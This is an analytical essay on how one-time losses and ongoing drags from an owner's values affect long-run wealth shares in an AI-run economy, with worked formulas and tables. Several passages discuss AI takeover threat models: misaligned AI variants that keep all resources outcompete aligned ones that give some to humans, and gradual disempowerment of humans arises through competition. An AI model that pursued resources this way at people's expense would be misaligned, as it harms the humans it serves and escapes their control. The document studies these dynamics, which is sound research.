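# Level and growth-rate effects of costly values on long-run wealth shares

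## Owners who reinvest through AI, and the costs their values impose

A cost can change an owner's long-run share of the world's wealth through a level effect or a growth-rate effect. A level effect lowers the owner's wealth relative to everyone else's by some proportion and then stops. A growth-rate effect slows the owner's growth, so the shortfall widens for as long as growth lasts. Economists use the distinction to study how policy changes would affect a country's growth, but it applies to any owner that reinvests, whether a person, a company, a foundation or a state. It matters most where wealth comes mostly from earlier wealth, because an owner who falls behind there can't use wages to catch up.

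Advanced AI could bring that situation about. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, explain why in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They use "capital" to mean everything productive besides labor. In the developed world, its owners have historically received between 20 and 40 percent of income, and workers have received the rest. The scarcity of workers also limited the gains from accumulating capital. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so each addition to the stock of machines lowered the return on machines and raised wages. Once robots and software can do every job, additional machines stay useful without additional workers, and the owners' share of income rises toward 100 percent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), which models taxes and transfers in such an economy, reaches much the same conclusion, that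 in the long run the distribution of capital alone determines the distribution of income.

According to Trammell and Patel, owners' holdings would stay in proportion to one another if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, and nobody suffered a shock to their wealth. Inequality would then settle at a high but steady level. They suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. The highest Gini coefficient on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If people continue to save different fractions of their income or earn different returns, inequality can keep widening.

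Trammell and Patel have the rich and the poor in mind, since the rich tend to save more and get into better investments. But saving less or earning lower returns than others reduces an owner's share of wealth over time, whatever the reason. An owner might earn less because it refuses to deceive its customers, or because it wants a forest left standing where a rival would put solar panels.

To isolate the effect of values, suppose that a few owners hold all the wealth and differ only in what they want. Each owner has AI systems that do the investing, building and managing. These systems are equally capable and obey their owners completely.

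This is an idealization, and perhaps its least believable assumption is that ownership will continue to mean what it means now. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave a historical reason for doubt in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly took no part in the huge new source of wealth that emerged. As Duvenaud understands the history, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became far richer. Owners with equally good AI advisers ought to avoid that mistake. Duvenaud also worries that people who contribute nothing to a machine economy may find that their claims on it are no longer honored. That is a separate problem, which the idealized case assumes away.

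### The strategy-stealing assumption

If every owner can do the same things equally well, their shares should hold steady, because the others can copy whatever works for one of them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave this idea its usual name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever strategy a group uses to gain influence over the long-run future, an equally large group with other values can use with similar success. This influence is flexible, meaning that the group can decide later what to use it for. The name comes from game theory, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could have used it.

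In Christiano's example, an AI with alien goals controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that about 99% of the future then goes to things humans want. Christiano credits the researcher Jessica Taylor with a symmetry argument for this. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI and as effective at gaining influence, none of the hundred parties has an advantage over any other. Each should therefore expect 1% of the total, and the human groups together should expect 99%.

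Taylor had proved a precise version in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* (2017). In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a prize, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric if swapping the players only swaps their shares. Taylor showed that in a symmetric game, if a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* greater than 1, then given the outsiders' policies it has a policy that secures an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* in every state of the world. Christiano's case is *k* = 100. The proof follows the informal argument. The coalition splits into *k* − 1 groups, each the same size as the group of outsiders, and each group picks its actions at random, independently of the others, with the same probabilities as the outsiders. By symmetry, each group has the same expected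 share as the outsiders, so the outsiders' expected share is at most 1/*k*.

The game suits the subject in one respect, since shares of wealth add up to 1. But Taylor shows that small coalitions are not guaranteed a share proportional to their size, using a game in which the prize goes to whoever picks the most popular of *k* actions. If a majority chooses one action at random and all its members play it, that action is always the most popular. An outsider guesses it only one time in *k*, so when *k* is large the majority takes nearly everything. An owner with 1% of the world's wealth therefore cannot count on keeping 1% just by being as clever as everyone else. A majority can also get less than its proportional share. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed to games in which a coalition of almost two thirds of the players gets no more than half.

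Taylor also raises the practical difficulty that an owner who wants to copy a strategy has to learn what it is and then adapt it to their own position. A rival's plan for its local mines is of little use to an owner on another continent until somebody works out an equivalent plan for that location.

For owners with different values, the weak point is instead that every player in the game chooses from the same list of actions and cares only about the size of its share. The proof allows a group to copy a rival's moves even if it finds some of them abhorrent, but a real group might refuse. Christiano himself went on to list ways in which the assumption can fail, some of which come from what the parties value.

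### Two kinds of tax

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this weak point in a 2025 talk. In one of his examples, strategy-stealing works. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competes with a machine that maximizes paperclips. Both need resources first, and neither goal is a handicap in getting them, because both competitors can invest, bargain and defend themselves in identical ways. They act differently only at the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips.

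Carlsmith also separated two reasons why an owner with good aims might fall behind. The first is that making an AI pursue those aims takes extra effort. Developers may have to spend more on training and checking, or accept a weaker system. This burden is called the alignment tax, and it may be greater for aims that are harder to measure. For example, counting clicks is easier than telling whether a reader is better off. The second reason is the content of the aims. An owner who will not lie, cheat or steal gives up whatever those actions would have earned.

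Carlsmith treats the second cost as a further form of alignment tax. To distinguish it from the first, this section calls it a "values tax", meaning any resources or growth that an owner gives up because of what it values, compared with a rival that cares only about growth. An owner subject to a values tax is called the burdened owner.

He thinks the values tax will outlast the alignment tax because solving alignment means that the AI does what its owner wants. If the owner wants it to turn down profitable frauds, a perfectly aligned AI turns down every one of them, and the owner forgoes the money, so better alignment can't remove this cost. The alignment tax may also affect relative wealth less than one would expect, because an owner who cares only about growth needs an obedient AI too, and a cost that both sides pay equally doesn't change their shares of wealth. The values tax, by definition,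 falls only on the owner whose values restrict the AI.

That definition makes the tax depend on the choice of rival. If two owners both refuse to lie, the refusal puts neither at a disadvantage to the other. When a questioner pressed him on this, Carlsmith conceded that he was free to pick the competitor that made his case look worst, and that it would be surprising if no possible value system had an advantage over one's own. The most important comparison is with a growth maximizer, a rival that reinvests everything in whatever grows fastest.

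In a conversation from June 2026, Patel argued that a couple of such owners would be enough, since their part of the economy would outgrow all the others. He also thinks that some of today's richest people come close, such as Mark Zuckerberg, who could turn his stake in Meta into dividends and spend them but prefers to have the company build more data centers. The economist Alex Imas replied that preferences seldom work like this, since people accumulate partly to be admired, and the tycoons of the past ended up building libraries. Patel answered that they did so because they were going to die. Imas granted that Patel's story would be right if somebody wanted accumulation for its own sake, and that he had no argument against a world in which a few exceptions suffice. Trammell added that the exceptions are already visible, and that in the past their fortunes went to heirs who squandered them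 or to foundations that spent them. The pure growth maximizer is therefore best understood as a limiting case, which real owners approach to different degrees. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the worry from wealth to power, arguing that those who do not prioritize accumulating power are likely to lose influence to those who do, even if the AI is aligned.

In 2025, Jan Kulveit, Duvenaud and colleagues gave the name "gradual disempowerment" to the worry that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. The loss would come from competition, which pushes civilization toward what Duvenaud, speaking to 80,000 Hours, called "growth for growth's sake". A values tax is one way this could happen even if every AI obeys its owner, because owners who want something besides growth would hold a shrinking share of wealth.

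### Shares, odds and rates of growth

Whether they would hold less and less depends on the kind of cost. A few definitions make this precise. An owner's wealth share is its wealth divided by the wealth of all owners. With two owners, it is often easier to use the share odds, which are the burdened owner's wealth divided by its rival's. Odds of 1 mean that each has 50%. A share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 1/3 give a share of 25%, and odds of 1/99 give a share of 1%. The odds are convenient because multiplying either owner's wealth by some factor multiplies or divides the odds by that same factor, whereas the change in the share also depends on its starting value.

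A growth rate is the proportion by which wealth increases in a year. Growth compounds when gains are reinvested and earn gains of their own: at 10% a year, 100 becomes 110 after one year and 121 after two. In *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (1988), the economist Robert Lucas calculates the number of years a doubling takes by dividing 69 by the growth rate in percent. Between 1960 and 1980, income per person grew by 1.4% a year in India and 7% in South Korea. At those rates, income doubles about every fifty years in India and every ten in South Korea, so over fifty years it multiplies by 2 in India and 32 in South Korea. If two owners started with equal wealth and grew it at these rates, after fifty years the slower one would have twice its original wealth, which would be one-sixteenth of the other's wealth and about 6% of their combined wealth.

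A growth-rate effect is a lasting difference in growth rates that keeps reducing the odds for as long as growth continues. A level effect multiplies the odds by a fixed factor once.

Both terms come from the economics of growth. Lucas used "growth effects" for changes that alter an economy's long-run growth rate, and "level effects" for changes that raise or lower its path without altering that rate. His leading example of a level effect was thrift in Robert Solow's 1956 model, where a country that saves more ends up richer than one that saves less but grows no faster in the long run. Other growth models give different answers. Lucas complained that even sophisticated discussions confused the two effects, and one of his calculations shows how easily this happens. Suppose a country removes an inefficiency that had been costing it 5% of its output, and the benefit arrives over ten years. The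 country grows about half a percentage point faster each year until the decade ends, so anyone watching its growth rate during that time would think the change was lasting.

The same confusion can arise with values. Whether a scruple costs its owner something every year or a great deal once does not settle what happens to the odds over a century of compounding, even though the first looks like a permanent brake and the second like a disaster. Suppose several owners reinvest through equally capable and obedient AI, and one of them pays a values tax. When does the tax cost that owner a fixed part of its share, and when does it keep eroding the share for as long as growth lasts? Which costs of real values belong to each kind, how large are they likely to be, and how much should a shrinking share trouble an owner whose wealth is still growing?

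## A one-time loss and a constant drag compared

Two owners start with equal wealth. One is a growth maximizer whose wealth grows at 10% a year, compounded continuously. The other is the burdened owner, whose values could cost it wealth in either of two ways. It might lose 20% of its wealth at the start, say by scrapping factories that it considers cruel, and then also grow at 10%. Or it might lose nothing at first but forgo a tenth of its growth every year, and so grow at 9%. The one-time loss leaves it with 44% of the combined wealth after one century and still 44% after five. The slower growth leaves it with 27% after one century and 0.7% after five.

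These figures assume constant returns, meaning that the growth rate of an owner's wealth does not depend on its size. The automated economy that Trammell and Patel describe comes close to this. If a hundred robots can build ten more in a year, eighty robots can build eight, so both fleets grow by 10%. An owner who gives away one in every ten new robots grows at 9%. Thrift therefore has a growth-rate effect in this economy, as Trammell and Patel note, whereas in Solow's model it had only a level effect. The assumption also excludes any advantage that large fortunes have in finding better investments.

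### The share odds over time

Call the rival's growth rate *g*. The growth gap, *d*, is the rival's growth rate minus the burdened owner's, and *L* is the fraction of its wealth that the burdened owner loses at the start. If growth compounds continuously, wealth that grows at rate *g* multiplies by e^(*gt*) in *t* years, where e is about 2.718. The two fortunes are then:

rival's wealth = rival's starting wealth × e^(*gt*)

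burdened owner's wealth = its starting wealth × (1 − *L*) × e^((*g* − *d*)*t*)

Dividing the burdened owner's wealth by its rival's gives the share odds. The growth that both owners have in common cancels out, which leaves:

share odds at time *t* = starting odds × (1 − *L*) × e^(−*dt*)

In the example the starting odds are 1. With a one-time loss of 20% and no growth gap, the odds are 0.8 at every later date, and the share is 0.8/(1 + 0.8), or 44.4%. With no initial loss and a gap of one percentage point a year, the odds are e^(−1), or 0.37, after 100 years, for a share of 27%. They are 0.14 after 200 years (a share of 12%) and 0.0067 after 500 (0.7%). Compounding gains once a year instead of continuously changes the share after a century only slightly, to 29%.

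If an owner bears both costs, the two factors multiply. After a century, its odds are 0.8 × 0.37, or 0.29, and its share is 23%.

The one-time loss is worse for the first 22 years, until slower growth has also reduced the odds to 0.8. The odds after the one-time loss stay at 0.8, because under constant returns nothing raises them again. Trammell and Patel make the same point about heirs who squander a fortune. They write that in an automated world, neither the spender nor the spender's descendants could ever really recover from the loss.

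The growth gap lowers the odds by the same percentage each year, but the yearly fall in the share varies. It equals the growth gap times the share times the rival's share. With a gap of one percentage point, an owner with half of the wealth loses a quarter of a percentage point in a year, while an owner with 99% loses only a hundredth of a point. The second owner's share would take about 460 years to fall to 50%, and another 460 to fall to 1%.

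In biology, the same equation describes how a faster-breeding type spreads through a population. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies it to competing variants of an AI system that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a fixed fraction of its resources to humans, and a misaligned variant leaves them nothing. If nobody penalizes the misaligned variant, it takes over however small its starting number. To keep it from spreading, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the fraction the aligned variant gives away. For instance, a 20% chance of losing half its resources would cancel its advantage over a variant that gives away 10%.

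### More than two owners

The formula holds for any pair of owners, so with many owners one can compare each with the fastest grower. An owner's odds against the fastest grower stay constant if the two grow equally fast and tend to zero otherwise. In the limit, the fastest growers therefore own everything, in proportion to their wealth after any one-time losses.

Suppose a third owner joins the example, and each starts with a third of the wealth. The first grows at 10%, the second loses 20% at the start and then grows at 10%, and the third grows at 9%. After a century they have 46%, 37% and 17% of the wealth. Over time, their shares approach 55.6%, 44.4% and zero. Patel's claim that a couple of growth maximizers would be enough to outgrow everybody else is correct in the limit, as long as they never stop reinvesting.

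Actual returns fluctuate, so the growth rate that determines the long-run outcome is the average of the logarithm of each year's growth factor, which accounts for the way gains and losses multiply. Suppose an investment gains 50% in half of all years and loses 40% in the other half. Its average return is 5% a year, but a good year followed by a bad one multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. An investment that earns 2% every year will eventually overtake it.

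*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses this average to study families of AI systems that multiply at different rates and fail at random. It shows that the logarithm of the ratio of one family's size to another's, divided by the number of generations, converges to the difference between their growth rates. The faster-growing family therefore eventually outnumbers the slower one by any factor, however large.

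Financial economists have found the same pattern among investors. *Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition* (2018) defines a strategy as surviving if it guarantees that an investor's share of market wealth stays above some positive floor. An investor with such a strategy can attain the highest long-run growth rate in the market. If the other investors' combined strategy remains different, that investor's share approaches 100%.

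Trammell and Patel draw a related conclusion from the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to risk to maximize the average logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, and some people invest roughly as the rule prescribes, the probability that those people own at least 99% of the world's wealth approaches 1 over time. The same holds for any other fraction below 100%. So a growth gap can come from an owner's attitude to risk as well as from its giving or scruples.

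### Measuring by growth instead of years

A one-point gap in growth rates is a tenth of the growth of an owner growing at 10%, but only a hundredth for one growing at 100%, so it is often more useful to express the gap as a fraction of growth. The fractional drag, written τ (tau), is the share of its growth rate that the burdened owner loses. An owner that grows at 9% while its rival grows at 10% has a fractional drag of 10%.

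With a drag of τ, the growth gap is τ × *g*, and the odds after *t* years multiply by e^(−τ*gt*). But e^(*gt*) is the number of times over that the rival's wealth has multiplied. Call this the growth factor, *G*. Then:

share odds = starting odds × (1 − *L*) × *G*^(−τ)

The formula now depends on total growth, not on the number of years. If the rival grows at 100% a year and the burdened owner at 90%, the burdened owner's share falls to 27% in ten years instead of a hundred, but the rival's wealth has multiplied by the same 22,000 in both cases. Growth can also speed up and slow down along the way without changing the result, as long as the burdened owner always loses the same fraction of it.

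Trammell and Patel give an example of how much the time needed for capital to shift can vary with the interest rate. An investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its taxes, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after around a decade if the interest rate is 5%, and after a year if it is 100%.

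Even growth that slows forever may not stop the burdened owner's relative decline. In another of Mohseni's models, the AIs produce a fixed amount in each period, so their combined resources increase by at most a constant amount and the percentage growth rate dwindles. Some AIs give part of their output to humans and others keep everything. As long as the givers leave humans better off than before AI, the keepers' resources rise without limit relative to the givers', so the givers cannot keep humans better off indefinitely. The decline would stop if growth ended or if the cost took a smaller and smaller fraction of it.

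The formula implies that the odds halve each time the rival's wealth doubles 1/τ times. At a drag of 10%, that takes ten doublings, or roughly thousandfold growth. At 1%, it takes a hundred doublings, or growth by a factor of about 10³⁰.

A constant drag τ has the same effect on the odds as a one-time loss *L* when 1 − *L* = *G*^(−τ), so the equivalent one-time loss is 1 − *G*^(−τ). A drag of 10% over thousandfold growth reduces the odds to 0.50, as if the owner had lost half its wealth on the first day and then kept pace. The following table gives the results for two owners who start out equal.

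| Fractional drag (τ) | Growth factor (*G*) | Share odds | Wealth share | Equivalent one-time loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.93 | 48.3% | 7% |
| 1% | 10¹⁰ | 0.79 | 44.3% | 21% |
| 1% | 10³⁰ | 0.50 | 33.4% | 50% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.50 | 33.4% | 50% |
| 10% | 10¹⁰ | 0.10 | 9.1% | 90% |
| 10% | 10³⁰ | 0.001 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Reaching the three growth factors takes about 70, 230 and 690 years at 10% a year, and about 7, 23 and 69 years at 100% a year.

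### Slow declines and large one-time losses

A share that falls toward zero may fall slowly. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith imagined competitors who want only to expand, and who burn each galaxy as fast as they can to reach the next one perhaps 1% faster. Suppose this made their growth rate 1.01 times everyone else's, and that everyone else refused to do the same. If the two groups started with equal wealth, the others would still have about a third of all wealth after the total had multiplied by 10³⁰. Whether they should worry depends on how much growth is still to come.

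A drag of 1% is about the size of some effects that economists regard as negligible. Lucas cites an example from the economist Edward Denison, who in 1961 put numbers on dozens of ways to speed up American growth. Denison estimated that eliminating all crime and rehabilitating all criminals would add at most 0.03 percentage points a year, or about a hundredth of the economy's growth rate of about 3%. Lucas concluded from such estimates that the growth rate of a whole economy is hard to change. At 3% growth, a country with a 1% drag would take some 230 years to fall 7% behind an otherwise identical country without one.

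The decline takes longer still if the growth maximizer starts out small. If it has 1% of all wealth and the rest belongs to owners with a drag of 10%, its wealth has to multiply by about 10²⁰ before it catches up with them. Lo and Zhao show more generally that the expected time for a faster-growing family of AIs to overtake a slower one is at least the logarithm of the faster family's initial disadvantage, divided by the growth gap.

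Lo and Zhao also simulate what happens after humans stop restricting which AI systems may multiply. Each AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between a few months and a year. In all three cases, helpful behavior averages at least 87% of AI activity over the first fifty generations. Its long-run levels are far lower, at 48%, 20% and 38%. The median time to approach those levels ranges from 600 to 2,200 generations. These numbers depend on parameters chosen for illustration, but they show that the early years of such a process may reveal little about where it ends.

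Luck can also hide the trend. Lo and Zhao show that random fluctuations in the logarithm of relative size grow only with the square root of the number of generations, whereas the effect of a growth gap grows in proportion to that number. The gap's effect eventually becomes larger than the fluctuations, but this may take a long time. Suppose chance moves the odds in the running example up or down by about 10% in a typical year. After a century of slower growth, the burdened owner would still have about a one in six chance of being ahead of its rival, falling to little more than one in a hundred after five centuries.

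A one-time loss is easy to underestimate. The *odds* do not get any worse after it, but the lost wealth would have grown along with everything else. If the burdened owner starts with 100 units and loses 20, then after a century of growth at 10%, compounded continuously, it has about 440,000 fewer units than it would have had without the loss.

A large enough one-time loss can also do more damage than any plausible drag. Suppose an owner with a drag of 10% could remove it by giving up half its wealth today. If it cares only about its eventual share, it should do so only if it expects the rival to grow more than about a thousandfold. Giving up 90% would make sense only if it expected the rival to grow by a factor of more than ten billion.

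An owner can suffer a one-time loss without spending anything. If it leaves its wealth idle for a year while deciding what it values, and then grows as fast as its rival, it loses a year's growth. When the rival grows at 10%, the delay lowers the odds by just under 10%. But Trammell and Patel think that interest rates in a fully automated economy will probably be many times higher than 5%. If the rival grows at 100%, one idle year takes an owner from half of all wealth to 27%. A 10% drag on 10% growth would take a century to cause the same loss of share.

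## When recurring costs add up to only a one-time loss

An owner can pay for its values every year forever and still keep a fixed share of all wealth, if the payments take a fraction of its wealth that shrinks fast enough. The yearly losses then add up to a level effect, equivalent to a single loss at the start. If the fraction shrinks too slowly, the owner's share still goes to zero, even though the cost eventually becomes too small to notice in any single year.

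### The finite-sum test

Let *c*ₜ be the fraction of its wealth that the burdened owner gives up in year *t*. Its rival gives up nothing, and the two otherwise grow at the same rate. Each year then multiplies the share odds by 1 − *c*ₜ, which gives one factor for every year so far:

share odds = starting odds × (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂) × (1 − *c*₃) × …

Suppose the owner never loses everything in a single year, so that every *c*ₜ is below 1. Its share then stays above zero in the limit exactly when the sum *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + … is finite.

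If the *c*ₜ have a finite sum, the owner's odds never fall below some positive level. Losing 10% and then 20% leaves 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, rather than 70%, because the second loss applies to a smaller amount. Likewise, any number of losses leaves at least 1 minus their sum. Because the sum of the *c*ₜ is finite, the losses after some year add up to less than 1/2, so from then on the owner never loses more than half of the odds it had in that year. Those odds were still positive, because the owner had suffered only a finite number of losses by then and none of them was total.

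Conversely, if the sum of the *c*ₜ grows without limit, the odds go to zero. This is because 1 − *c* is never greater than e^(−*c*). With *c* = 0.1, the two numbers are 0.900 and 0.905. Multiplying this inequality over all years shows that the odds are at most the starting odds times e^(−sum of the *c*ₜ), which goes to zero as the sum grows.

Any constant fraction fails the test, because its sum grows without limit. Even 1% a year adds up to 1 after a century and 2 after two centuries. A fraction that shrinks toward zero may pass or fail. For example, a cost of 1/*t*² passes, but a cost of 1/*t* fails. Both start in year 2 because either would take everything in year 1. The 1/*t*² cost takes a quarter of the owner's wealth in year 2, a ninth in year 3 and a sixteenth in year 4. These fractions add up to about 0.64, and the odds fall toward exactly half their starting value, reaching 0.505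 of it after a century.

The second series of costs takes half of the owner's wealth, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. These costs multiply the ratio of the owner's wealth to its rival's by 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ..., which cancels to 1/n by year n. An owner who started level with its rival has about 1% of their combined wealth in year 100 and 0.1% in year 1,000.

The decline is quick only because the early costs are so large. If the owner pays a hundredth as much, 1% in year 1, half a percent in year 2 and a third of a percent in year 3, the sum is still infinite and the share still goes to zero, but after ten billion years the odds would have fallen by only about a fifth. One cannot tell from a record of past costs, however long, whether the total will be finite or infinite. One has to know why the cost is falling and whether it will keep falling at the same pace.

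If the owner's values sometimes bring it a gain, one has to add the logarithms of the yearly factors instead of the percentages, as with fluctuating returns.

### Costs that shrink too slowly

Research on which investors survive in a market uses this logarithmic version of the test and includes a realistic example of a cost that shrinks like 1/*t*. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) models a market in which one of several outcomes occurs each period, with fixed probabilities that the traders may not know. Each trader divides all its wealth among assets that each pay off in only one outcome. A trader who bets nothing on an outcome loses everything when that outcome occurs, which is the case *c*ₜ = 1 that the test rules out. The best policy is to divide wealth in proportion to the true probabilities.

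A trader's regret is how far the logarithm of its wealth falls short of what the best fixed division of that wealth would have achieved in hindsight. At every date, the logarithm of the ratio of one trader's wealth to another's equals the second trader's regret minus the first's, plus the logarithm of the starting ratio. Easley and colleagues conclude that a trader survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some constant.

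This standard is harsher than the one computer scientists usually apply, under which a learning method succeeds if its average regret per period goes to zero. A method whose total regret grows like the logarithm of time easily meets their standard, but it loses its entire market share to a trader who knows the probabilities.

The extra regret can come simply from having more to learn. A Bayesian trader starts with a probability for each theory it considers possible and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that markets select among such traders by how many unknown quantities they have to estimate. According to their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), each additional unknown adds about half the logarithm of time to the trader's shortfall. The odds therefore fall like 1 over the square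 root of time, apart from a random factor that does not grow. In period *t* the cost is about 1/(2*t*) of the trader's wealth, and after 10,000 periods the odds are down to roughly a hundredth.

Both traders in this comparison eventually learn the truth, and their average growth rates converge. Blume and Easley point out that looking only at averages over time would miss the difference between the traders. Comparing long-run growth rates will therefore detect every constant drag, but two owners can have the same long-run growth rate while one owner's share goes to zero.

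Easley and colleagues also describe a cost that shrinks fast enough. An ordinary Bayesian trader who has become nearly certain of one theory takes a long time to notice that the world has changed. To guard against this, the trader can add a little weight to every theory after each revision, so that it never quite rules any out. If the added weight in period *t* is 1/*t*², the total cost stays bounded as long as the world does not change, and the trader survives even against a competitor who knows the truth. But the weights of discarded theories still become very small. When the world does change, the trader needs a while to build them up again, and its regret grows like the logarithm of time.

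A mistake that never shrinks has a growth-rate effect, though perhaps a weak one. Suppose a trader always assigns a 51% chance to an event whose true chance is 50%. In this model, it loses about 0.02% of its wealth per period relative to a trader who assigns the correct chance. The ratio of its wealth to the other trader's halves after about 3,500 periods. That could take a few hours with automated trading or several thousand years with annual decisions.

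### Fixed sums and growing sums

Under constant returns, the commonest way for a cost to pass the test is to stay the same in absolute terms while wealth grows. Suppose the burdened owner has 100 units of wealth, pays *F* = 2 units every year, and earns *g* = 10% on the rest, compounded continuously. It could set aside a fund of 20 units on the first day. The fund earns 2 units a year, which covers the payment forever, and the other 80 units grow exactly as fast as the rival's wealth. Whether or not the owner really keeps a separate fund, its wealth follows the same path:

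owner's wealth = (starting wealth − *F*/*g*) × e^(*gt*) + *F*/*g*

A fixed yearly sum is therefore equivalent to a one-time loss of *F*/*g*, the size of the fund. In this example the loss is 20%, and an owner who started level with its rival ends up with 44% of their combined wealth. The owner falls behind gradually, with 87% of its rival's wealth after ten years and 80% after fifty. In the first year the payment takes a fifth of the owner's growth, leaving 8%, but after ten years its wealth is growing at 9.2%, and the rate continues to rise toward 10%.

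Development economists know this pattern from poor countries, where people must consume a certain amount to stay alive. *Economic growth with subsistence consumption* (Steger 2000) models an economy with constant returns that needs a certain amount of capital just to provide for subsistence. Only the capital above that amount grows. The growth rate starts low and rises toward its long-run value, which can take a long time if the economy has little capital to spare at the start. In one of Steger's calculations, an economy with less than 1% of its capital to spare needs nearly 200 years to close half the gap to its long-run growth rate. A burdened owner whose fixed costs use up nearly all its income would look, for generations, as if those costs had permanently lowered its growth rate.

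If *F*/*g* is greater than the owner's wealth, the owner cannot afford the fund and eventually runs out of money. With payments of 12 a year, the 100 units are gone after about 18 years. With payments of exactly 10, the owner's wealth stays at 100 while the rival's grows, so the owner's share goes to zero. The same threshold appears in *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Ruin under Borrowing Constraints*, which notes that a person whose wealth reaches yearly consumption divided by the safe interest rate can keep consuming at that level with no risk of running out.

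A fixed payment is more dangerous when returns are risky. *Sustainability in the Stochastic Ramsey Model* (2015) examines an owner who makes the same payment each period, invests the rest at a random return, and fails once its wealth drops below the payment. Suppose the owner starts with 100 and pays 10 a year, and that each year the investment either gains 50% or loses 20%, with equal probability. The average return is 15%, and at a steady 15% the owner could pay forever. But there is a 1 in 32 chance that the first five years are all bad, which would leave the owner with less than 6, too little for the next payment. A rival with no payments would still have 33 after the same five years and could recover. The rule of *F*/*g* thus understates the danger to an owner whose fixed costs are high relative to its wealth.

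If the yearly payment grows at a rate *h* that is lower than *g*, the owner needs a fund of *F*/(*g* − *h*). With a first payment of 2 units, payment growth of 5% a year doubles the one-time loss from 20 units to 40. At 8%, the fund would take all 100 units. The owner's wealth then grows at 8% along with the payments, and its share goes to zero. At 9%, the fund would have to be 200 units, and the owner runs out of money after 69 years. Payments that grow more slowly than the rival's wealth therefore produce a level effect only if the owner can afford the fund at the start.

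A cost may also depend on the owner's wealth without being proportional to it. Suppose it again starts at 2 units a year but rises with the square root of wealth, so that an owner who becomes four times as rich pays twice as much. The eventual loss is 36%. If the cost is instead proportional to wealth, it takes 2% every year, and the owner's wealth grows at 8% a year permanently. That is a growth-rate effect, but the owner never goes broke, because its payments grow more slowly when its wealth does. If the payments instead rose in proportion to its rival's wealth, they would grow at 10% a year, and an owner that started with 100 units would have nothing left after fifty years.

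### Delays

Lost time can be treated like lost money in all these calculations. If an owner's wealth doesn't grow for *D* years while its rival's grows at rate *g*, the owner's wealth relative to the rival's falls by a fraction 1 − e^(−*gD*). For one year without growth, the fall is 9.5% if the rival grows at 10% and 63% if it grows at 100%.

When an owner stops repeatedly and the growth rate is constant, only the total time lost matters, so its share stays above zero if that total is finite. Suppose an owner stops for a year to review its plans, with each later review taking half as long as the one before. The pauses total no more than two years, which at 10% growth reduces its relative wealth by at most 18%. If the reviews instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total grows without limit and the share goes to zero, just as with a monetary cost of 1/*t*. An owner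 that always rests one day in ten has a fractional drag of 10%, whatever the growth rate.

A costly value can also slow growth itself. If the burdened owner always takes 10% longer than the rival to double its wealth, its growth rate is the rival's divided by 1.1, a drag of 9.1%. By the time the rival has doubled its wealth eleven times, the owner has doubled its own ten times, so the ratio of the owner's wealth to the rival's has halved. The competitors in Carlsmith's example gain this kind of advantage because they burn each galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, saving time on every journey.

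The drag is less predictable if the owner pauses for a fixed time in each doubling, perhaps to reconsider what it wants to do with its greater power. At 10% growth, a doubling takes almost seven years, so a month's pause adds about 1% to it. At 100% growth, a doubling takes a little over eight months, and the same pause adds 12%. If growth sped up and the owner kept pausing for a month in each doubling, its drag would increase even though its values and behavior had not changed.

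### How faster growth changes each cost

The table below compares five costs at three rates of continuous growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) calls growth in world output "explosive" when it exceeds the middle rate, 30% a year. One-time losses are percentages of the owner's wealth, and drags are percentages of that wealth's growth rate.

| Cost | Kind of effect | At 5% growth | At 30% growth | At 100% growth |
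|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of wealth every year | Drag | 20% | 3.3% | 1% |
| 2 units a year, from a starting wealth of 100 | One-time loss | 40% | 6.7% | 2% |
| A single pause of one year | One-time loss | 4.9% | 26% | 63% |
| A month's pause in every doubling | Drag | 0.6% | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Every doubling takes 10% longer | Drag | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Faster growth reduces the effect of costs in money if the competition ends when wealth reaches a certain size, but not if it lasts a given number of years. Suppose an owner gives up 1% of its wealth every year. By the time the rival's wealth has multiplied a thousandfold, the odds have fallen to 0.25 at 5% growth but only to 0.93 at 100% growth. After a century, they are 0.37 at either rate. Costs in time, by contrast, have a larger effect when growth is faster.

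A fixed annual payment becomes cheaper by either measure as growth speeds up. Paying two units a year would bankrupt an owner with 100 units if growth were below 2%, but would be a minor expense at 100% growth. If growth is 5% for twenty years and 100% ever after, the payments are equivalent to a one-time loss of 26 units, and those made after the first twenty years account for less than one of these units. Most of the loss from fixed payments therefore comes before growth speeds up.

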